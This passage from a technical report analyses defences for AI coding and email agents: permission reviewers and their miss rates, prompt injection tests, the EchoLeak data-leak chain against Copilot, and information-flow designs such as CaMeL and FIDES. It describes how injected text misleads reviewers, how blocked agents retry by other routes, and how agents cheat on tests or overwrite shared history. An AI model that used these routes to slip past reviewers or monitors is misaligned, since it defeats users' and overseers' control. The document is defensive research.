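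*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught many more attempts to cheat on tests than one that saw only the agent's actions. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, because reasoning that an agent produces while choosing an action differs from an explanation it offers to get the action approved. The difference could disappear if developers trained the agent on the monitor's verdicts, because the agent might then learn to write reasoning that passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises keeping the verdict out of anything the model is optimised for. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitor as complementary. Its reviewer can catch a harmful action whose motive the agent has concealed, while a monitor that reads reasoning can catch bad intentions behind an action that looks harmless.

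### How often the reviewers are wrong

Auto mode works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding whether to overturn the block. Anthropic published these results for the first released version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
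|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the reviewer and ten of them are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about eight and wrongly block 40. Programmers would probably turn off a reviewer that blocked 850 harmless actions.

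The 17% figure matters most for ordinary users because it comes from actions agents actually attempted, but 52 cases give only a rough estimate. If nine of the 52 got through, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something for the user's consent. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. These errors come from the text that auto mode keeps. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. The current documentation says that a user's approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous.

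Ambiguous requests are therefore hard for this reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests that were written to leave the scope or the risk unclear. The system as a whole missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits inside the project folder never reach the reviewer. This result is consistent with the 17% figure, since ordinary requests are less ambiguous, but it shows how much the miss rate depends on what users ask for.

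OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases, because its own staff's sessions contained too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied | 99.3% |
| Sessions in a hard monitoring benchmark with at least one action denied | 96.1% |
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, approved by users, that Auto-review also approved | 99.1% |

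The 99.3% covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the extra misses were not serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The 99.1% is hard to interpret because users approve nearly everything, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous actions that the user should have refused.

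The miss rates of 9.7% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic don't show that giving the reviewer more text works better, because one test used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, and the reviewers ran on different models. OpenAI's 99.3% result does suggest that a reviewer can read tool outputs and still stop most injected actions, at least when the injection is aimed at the agent.

Cursor has published less about its reviewer and gives no detection rate. Gomes and McPeak collected about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions, reduced them to 6,122 labelled actions, and added synthetic cases of rare dangers such as changes to live data. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. We can't tell whether a 4% block rate is too strict or too lenient without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

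### The July 2026 prompt injection test

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and did not show the scenarios to Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible step that could harm the user, such as sending out private data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no reviewer | With the company's reviewer |
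|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The bottom right figure, 5.83%, is higher than the 0.09% for Claude models with no reviewer. The agents' own resistance to injection therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two products. If three Claude models each faced 720 attempts, 0.09% would be two successes, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that count successful attacks. When an agent ignores an injected instruction, it never proposes the harmful action, so the test doesn't show whether the reviewer would have allowed it.

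The result for Codex is more informative about its reviewer because the underlying model was the same in both conditions. Successful attacks fell by 69%, from about 137 in 720 to 42. But the sandbox was on in only one of the conditions, which may account for part of the drop.

The test therefore can't show whether hiding tool outputs from the reviewer helps. Auto mode also includes a separate detector that scans tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones, so either the detector or the hidden outputs could explain a difference between Claude with and without auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 scenarios only when auto mode was on, and this result has the same two possible causes. To isolate the effect of hiding tool outputs, a tester would have to run attacks aimed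 at the reviewer against the same agent and reviewer, once with the reviewer receiving tool outputs and once without. Anthropic's comparison on overeager actions did vary what the reviewer received in this way, but it involved no attacker.

The July test has several other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so they weren't tailored to either reviewer. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, which lacked the protections that each company builds into its browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts are independent, or about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are independent. Both reviewers can be defeated. Trębacz and colleagues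 say that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports an attack on auto mode that its discoverer says works 80% of the time.

### Facts the system gathers itself

A reviewer that ignores the agent's account may still need information that the command doesn't show. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository belongs to the programmer's team, but it's a leak if anyone can read it. Because the agent may be mistaken or misled by a prompt injection, Anthropic has the software check which kind of repository it is instead of relying on the agent to tell the reviewer.

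Before an upload, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself uses Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to check for such work and passes the result to the reviewer. The result includes new files that Git isn't yet tracking, even if the project's settings tell Git to leave them out. Organisations can also list the repositories, storage areas and internet domains they trust, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

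These facts make the reviewer more accurate without giving the agent or an attacker a way to persuade it. They work best when the agent can't change what the software checks, so auto mode trusts only the repository addresses configured when the session started. If the agent adds or changes one later, the reviewer treats the new address as outside the user's trusted environment.

Anthropic has some evidence that the extra facts help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic changed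 the reviewer's rules on handling data at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms on these records rose or fell.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that shows the reviewer what a command does before the reviewer decides whether to allow it. Caper saves the state of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command there with the network off. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which connections it attempted. The reviewer, a language model, compares this record with the user's request. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state.

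The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the same reviewing model performed when given different information.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
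| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the whole dialogue reduced harm, but it also made the reviewer more suspicious of harmless tools. The reviewer could tell harmful tools from harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects. Adding the dialogue to those effects made the results slightly worse, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. This fits Anthropic's finding that more text can lower accuracy, although the numbers are small. The test also favors a reviewer that reads little, because destroying the protected file was always wrong. If some users had wanted the file deleted, the reviewer would have needed to read the request.

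On the same 102 tasks, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the figure fell to 6.9%. With CARE, which checks commands against written rules and sends unclear cases to a language model, 69.6% of the tasks ended in harm. Persuasion doesn't affect its rules, but the command they check is the same whether or not the tool is harmful.

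Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around hidden effects, so they show Caper at its best. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither set included an attacker who knew about Caper. Caper's report also quotes some of the changed text, and removing those quotations raised the rate of harm in the hidden-tool tasks from 7.8% to 13.7%. But the quotations expose the reviewer to words that an attacker may have written. A fact gathered by the system is therefore safest when it is a short value chosen from a fixed set, such as whether a repository is public, because it can't carry an attacker's words to the reviewer.

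The operator is another source of information that the agent doesn't control. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested reviewers on synthetic tool calls with and without written examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The examples raised the detection rates of all 23 models by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno makes a competing approval product, but has released the data and rules so others can repeat the test.

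### Judgement without a guarantee

Trębacz and colleagues concede that, compared with traditional security systems, Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". By expressivity they mean that the reviewer can consider what the user wanted and what an action would do, which a list of commands can't. The same deletion may be what one user asked for but disastrous during another task. Fixed rules for such cases would either block a lot of useful work or allow a lot of dangerous commands.

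A model reviewer can decide the same case differently each time, and this is easy to observe. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly and looked for ones that their reviewer might allow six times and block four. They took such inconsistency as a sign of an unclear policy and tightened the instructions. The more serious problem is that nobody can guarantee in advance that a model will never approve a particular action. OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide such guarantees. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the reviewer as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and to use the allowlist mode if they want strict control.

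Retries add to the risk, because a blocked agent usually looks for another way. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct the agent not to work around a block, and limit how often it can try. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops after three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. In most sessions, Claude Code now tells the agent only which rule it broke, which helps it less in rewording the attempt than a written explanation would.

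A restriction that a user states in conversation can also stop applying. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything, auto mode blocks uploads as long as the reviewer can read that message. In a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message, which ends the restriction. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the model reviews anything.

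## Assistants that read email and documents: detecting bad instructions or limiting actions

Email assistants need firm guarantees too, because any stranger can send them text. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, reads the emails and files its user can open, so an outsider can give it instructions by emailing the user. Microsoft tries to detect such instructions and also limits what Copilot can do if it follows one. Researchers have since built assistants around limiting actions. Injected text can't determine which actions these assistants take, but they usually complete fewer tasks.

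### Microsoft's two kinds of defence

In July 2025 Microsoft divided its defences into two kinds. A *probabilistic* defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some attempts. A *deterministic* defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains language models. Microsoft attributes the misses to randomness, but text can steer even a model that always gives the same verdict on the same input, as in the CV example.

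Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, is a probabilistic defence. It is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. Spotlighting, another probabilistic defence, marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a test in which Spotlighting cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. It also cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates for most of those defences were near zero.

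The deterministic defences include blocking known ways for data to leave. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image. When a browser loads an image from an outside server, it sends that server a request, which can carry information. Microsoft blocked this route and similar ones, such as certain untrusted links.

The block works without recognising the attack. Even if an email completely misleads Copilot, the data can't leave through an image the browser never requests. The block doesn't guarantee that data can't leave by other routes.

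Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, much as the NCSC advises. It considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem, so it uses classifiers to detect them and fixed rules to limit the damage. For some remaining risks, it leaves the decision to the user. For instance, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

### EchoLeak and the route left open

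In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three safeguards that failed:

- The classifier did not flag the email as an injection.
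- A fixed rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every form of link.
- An allowlist of addresses for loading images included a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to addresses outside the list.

The link rule failed as denylists often do, because it missed a form of link its writers hadn't anticipated. The allowlist blocked every address that was not on it, but one permitted address could be used to reach all the blocked ones. Whoever maintains an allowlist therefore needs to know what each permitted destination can do with the data it receives.

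Aim Labs reported the problem privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and published an advisory on 11 June. Aim Security's Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) also lists no exploitation.

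According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began removing embedded images from incoming outside content, along with the links that the old rule had missed. It reportedly also gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Keeping Copilot from reading an email prevents that email from steering it, but also means Copilot can't answer questions about the email.

### Six designs that restrict the agent

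A defender who closes one route at a time has to keep looking for the next one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a broader principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still change |
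|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a few predefined actions and never receives the results | None of the agent's actions |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | The content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
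| Two models | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The values the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program from the request, which then runs on the untrusted data | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The search based on the prompt, but not the reply's wording |

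Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Under the second design, the agent decides in advance to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

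### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the two-model design. The planning model uses a label to refer to a value that the second model extracts, and ordinary software fills in the value later, so the planner never processes the untrusted text. But the planned action may still be carried out with a wrong value. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a plan to send a document to an address given in meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the second model return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

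Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, adds a check on the values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

1. *The planner* is a language model that receives the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. *The reader* is a language model with no tools. The program calls it to extract information from untrusted text.
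3. *The interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. *The policies* are written rules. Before a tool call, they examine the call, its arguments and their tags, then allow or deny it.

A value's tags carry over to anything computed from it. In these systems, a result normally counts as untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who can read all the inputs can read the result. If Ana and Bob can read one file, and Bob and Carla can read another, only Bob can read a summary of both.

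Suppose Bob has emailed to ask for this year's budget, and the user tells the assistant to send Bob the document he wants at the address in his email. The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch Bob's latest email.
2. Ask the reader for the document's name and the address.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Send it to that address.

The name and the address both come from an email, so the interpreter tags them as untrusted. The document has its own list of people allowed to read it. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send a document only to someone on that list, and otherwise requires it to ask the user. The outcome depends on what the reader returns.

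| Document | Address | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| This year's budget | Bob's | The assistant sends it |
| This year's budget | A stranger's | The policy stops it and asks the user |
| The salary file, which Bob may not read | Bob's | The policy stops it and asks the user |
| Last year's budget, which Bob may read | Bob's | The assistant sends the wrong document |

An injection in the email can steer the reader into any of these answers. It can't add a fifth step, such as deleting files, because the planner wrote the program before either model had read the email. It also can't change the policy that stops a stranger from reading the budget. CaMeL's two language models might be easy to steer, but its protection comes from controlling what reaches the planner and what the program may do with the reader's answers.

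The policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the possible paths through the program before it runs and can return the program to the planner for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

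### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks, such as sending messages and making payments, in which testers can plant injections. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. Let p be the share of tasks in which the assistant meets an injection, and z the share of those injections that would succeed without CaMeL. Let D be the damage from a successful attack and V the value of a completed task. If CaMeL stops every attack, it is worth its cost when

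p × z × D > 0.07 × V

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection and one injection in ten would succeed. CaMeL is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more damage than 700 completed tasks are worth. If only one injection in 500 would succeed, which was Claude Opus 5's rate for single attempts in Anthropic's test, the threshold rises to 35,000 tasks. A leaked mailbox could plausibly do that much damage to a company, unlike a bad restaurant booking. The calculation leaves out CaMeL's running costs, which *ToolFence* (2026) describes as substantial because a task may require a new program, further attempts after errors and extra calls to the reader.

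Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in task completion in a harder setting, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no security policies, so the drop comes from separating planning from reading. Policies would probably block more tasks. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so the developers had to document every tool's output format.

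They also tested a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so CaMeL had none left to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the model immune, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested. As models improve, the case for CaMeL depends less on the attacks it stops in benchmarks and more on its guarantee against attacks nobody has tried yet.

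The guarantee can fail when agents work together. If one agent includes untrusted text in its instructions to another, the second agent's planner treats that text as part of a trusted request. Every attack in the table that succeeded despite CaMeL exploited this gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the guarantee fails for any hierarchy of agents in which a tool returns untrusted data. As with EchoLeak, each rule worked as written, and the attacks used a connection between permitted parts.

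The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the separation. None of the attacks succeeded against it. It lowered completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### FIDES and Prudentia

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft's researchers. FIDES also labels data by how trusted it is and who is allowed to read it. Its policies allow a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. They can also limit outgoing data to recipients who are already allowed to read it.

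Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner chooses its actions one at a time. The system hides untrusted text from the planner, which can still read it on request. If it does, its later decisions count as untrusted, so the policies may block them. FIDES can also have a separate model answer a narrow question with only yes or no, such as whether an email requests a meeting. Jacob and colleagues used a similar restriction. A policy might allow actions based on the yes-or-no answer.

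Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the yes-or-no feature. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
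| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped all the injections for both agents, so FIDES's advantage is that it completes more tasks under them. Averaged over the four areas, it completed 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with policies. The unprotected agent completed 84%, so protection with FIDES lowered task completion by 34 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, this loss was smaller, and FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 points.

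Much of the loss in banking is unavoidable under these policies. Many of the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. A genuine bill and a forged one both arrive as untrusted files, so a rule based only on their origin has to treat them alike. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depended on data the agent had to read first, compared with 5% for office work.

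Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overstate the price. Protected agents have to finish without human help, while the ordinary agent takes consequential actions that many real products would ask a person to approve. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could complete without any approvals. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

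| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with approval required for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, tells the planner what the policies are so that it can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole email instead of approving each resulting action. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini as the model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES. When it could ask for approvals, it completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

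This way of counting assumes that a person would stop every harmful action. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the ordinary agent is probably less safe than it appears in the comparison. Asking people fewer questions should reduce their fatigue, but each endorsement then matters more. Someone who endorses an email without noticing an injected instruction approves that instruction too.

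Agents can do some tasks just as well without seeing untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites containing injections. Neither task requires reading what other people wrote. Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in all eight comparisons. Hiding the injected text also kept it from distracting the agent.

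### The same gap for every model

In a November 2026 study, Aljumaily and colleagues compared fixed rules with model-based defences against the same attacks. They wrote 13 tasks and gave the agents 12 simulated tools, including some for sending email and changing industrial settings. They ran 156 attacks under each defence on each of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

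| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a model-based detector | 10% | 0% |
| Allowlist of tools | 42% | 67% |
| Stricter checks on each tool's arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1% | 8% |

The last defence, a monitor that permits only what the task requires, let through two attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 occurred in one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings and the injection got it to write a false one. The monitor had the same gap for both models, but the larger model followed the injection more often.

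The detector did better than the monitor with the larger model, stopping all 156 attacks, but none of these attacks was tailored to the detector. The monitor's advantage is that a defender can work out in advance what it permits, which nobody can do for the detector. For example, a defender who knows that false pressure reports can get past the monitor can have a person check pressure reports.

The quality of the rules also made a large difference. The allowlist of tools would have let through 27 of 33 harmful variants of the attacks, simple checks on arguments 18, stricter checks 6, and task-specific permissions 1. Many tasks require an email tool, so restricting which tools the assistant can use protects very little unless the rules also limit who receives the message.

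The task-specific monitor's low failure rate is partly a result of the test's design, because its permissions matched the list of authorised actions that Aljumaily and colleagues used for scoring. This match also helps explain why the monitor did not reduce usefulness, with the larger model completing 99% of harmless tasks both with and without it. In practice, some rules would be missing. In a simulation with a fully compromised agent, the average worst harm on a ten-point scale rose from 0.69 when all the rules were in place to 1.62 when each rule had a one in five chance of being absent.

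### False content and inferred policies

An agent whose actions are limited can still produce wrong content, as in the false pressure report. The user asked for a report and the agent is allowed to write one, but what it writes is wrong. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email contains an instruction that makes the assistant produce an empty summary of the user's messages. The assistant still sends the summary to the right person, so the policy does not block it.

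Origin tracking can show that a summary contains untrusted material, but every summary of incoming email contains some. A rule that required trusted content would stop the assistant from summarising any incoming email. A person or a language model therefore has to judge whether the content is true, and the model would have to read text that may steer it. False content can also cause serious harm. Aljumaily and colleagues gave every unauthorised file the same low severity score whatever it contained, but an engineer who acts on a false pressure reading could cause an accident.

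Someone also has to decide what the policies should allow. Willison is nervous about leaving this to users, because he has worked on application security for two decades and still finds one major cloud provider's permission system hard to understand. One set of rules for everyone is likely to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others, but few people will write a new policy each time they ask an assistant to send a document.

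A language model can write the policy instead. For example, CaMeLoT can turn a user's request into formal requirements for the plan. Ordinary software then checks that the requirements refer to real tools. Nikolaou and colleagues designed that check to reject malformed requirements, but it probably wouldn't detect a requirement that the model left out. The interpreter would then enforce the incomplete policy as written.

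If the model that writes the policy receives only the user's request, it can still make mistakes, but an outsider's email can't cause them. This works for a request such as "send Bob the budget", which names both the document and the recipient, but not for a request to do whatever the accountant's latest email says. The model would have to read that email to know which actions the request authorises, and a forged email could then influence what the policy allows.

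## Using a fixed rule and a model together

Microsoft uses both classifiers and fixed limits to protect the same assistant, and many other defenders can also run a rule and a model together. How the defender combines the two results determines whether the pair keeps the rule's resistance to manipulation.

### Three ways to combine two verdicts

A defender can block an item if either check flags it, or only if both do. The defender can also run the rule first, then have the model review the blocked items and release any it classifies as false alarms.

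| Rule's verdict | Model's verdict | Either can block | Both must block | Model reviews the rule's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Block | Allow | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Block | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed (the model never reads it) |
| Allow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two columns have the same outcomes. Reviewing only the items the rule blocks uses the model less often, but either way an item gets through if the model passes it. Auto mode's two stages and the contract cascade work the same way but use two models, so an attacker only needs to steer the reviewing model.

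The next table uses the invented detection rates from the break-even calculation. It assumes that each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless items and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Untailored attacks caught | Tailored attacks caught | Harmless items blocked, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60% | 60% | 100 |
| Model alone | 95% | 10% | 100 |
| Either can block | 98% | 64% | 199 |
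| Both must block, or model reviews the rule's blocks | 57% | 6% | 1 |

A fixed rule and a model together catch more tailored and untailored attacks than either would alone if each can block an attack by itself. This is true whatever share of the attacks is tailored. If both must agree to block an attack, they catch fewer than either would alone.

Blocking an attack when either check flags it protects against steering even if the checks aren't independent, although the exact figures depend on that assumption. If the rule catches a share r of attacks and the model a share m, at least one of them catches between max(r, m) and min(1, r + m). For tailored attacks, that is between 60% and 70%. Even if attackers steered the model every time, the rule would still catch 60%. If both checks must flag an attack to block it, detection can't exceed the smaller of r and m, and it falls to zero if steering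 always works.

This protection doesn't extend to evasion. If half the attackers can switch to a route the rule doesn't cover, the guaranteed minimum for the pair falls to 30%.

### Letting the model add blocks but not lift them

Given these figures, the safe way to combine the checks is to let a check that attackers can manipulate add restrictions but not lift them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies this principle to a series of checks on AI agents, each of which can change "allow" to "block" but not the reverse. Adding a check, like adding a feature to a monotone classifier's input, therefore can't make the result more permissive. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies the same idea to risk estimates, which can help decide what people should review but can't override a fixed prohibition.

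Claude Code's permission rules follow a similar order. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies rules that deny an action, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it. The software, not the model, enforces these rules, so nothing the model reads can switch them off. But the order prevents useful exceptions. If a rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a second rule allowing one harmless command has no effect, and someone has to rewrite the first rule. Anthropic also warns that a rule matching a command's text is not a security boundary, because the agent may start the same program in another way.

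The main drawback of the principle is more false alarms. In the invented example, adding the rule to the model catches another 3% of untailored attacks and 54% of tailored ones, but also blocks about another 1% of harmless items. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, then for every 100,000 items the rule blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones and catches 3 more attacks if none are tailored, or 54 more if all are.

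| Share of attacks that are tailored | Extra attacks caught | Extra false alarms for each extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 330 |
| 20% | 13% | 75 |
| 60% | 34% | 29 |

If 20% of attacks are tailored, adding the rule is worthwhile only if one missed attack does more harm than 75 false alarms. Otherwise, the defender again has to choose one check or the other.

The defender must also choose between the rule and the model if they can't accept more false alarms than before. Incer and colleagues avoided extra false alarms by using stricter thresholds in their combined malware classifier, but its guaranteed detection was then lower than that of the monotone classifier alone. A rule that raises very many false alarms, such as the pattern-based one in *StepShield*, is even harder to combine with a model, because blocking everything the rule flagged would make a system unusable, however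 good the model was.

As with monotone classifiers, an attacker may still be able to get someone else's harmless work blocked, which matters if delays are expensive.

### Clearing false alarms without trusting the model

Static analysers, programs that look for bugs in code without running it, raise many false alarms, so developers might want a language model to review them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 433 alarms at the technology company Tencent, 328 of which were false. Methods combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping a high share of the real bugs.

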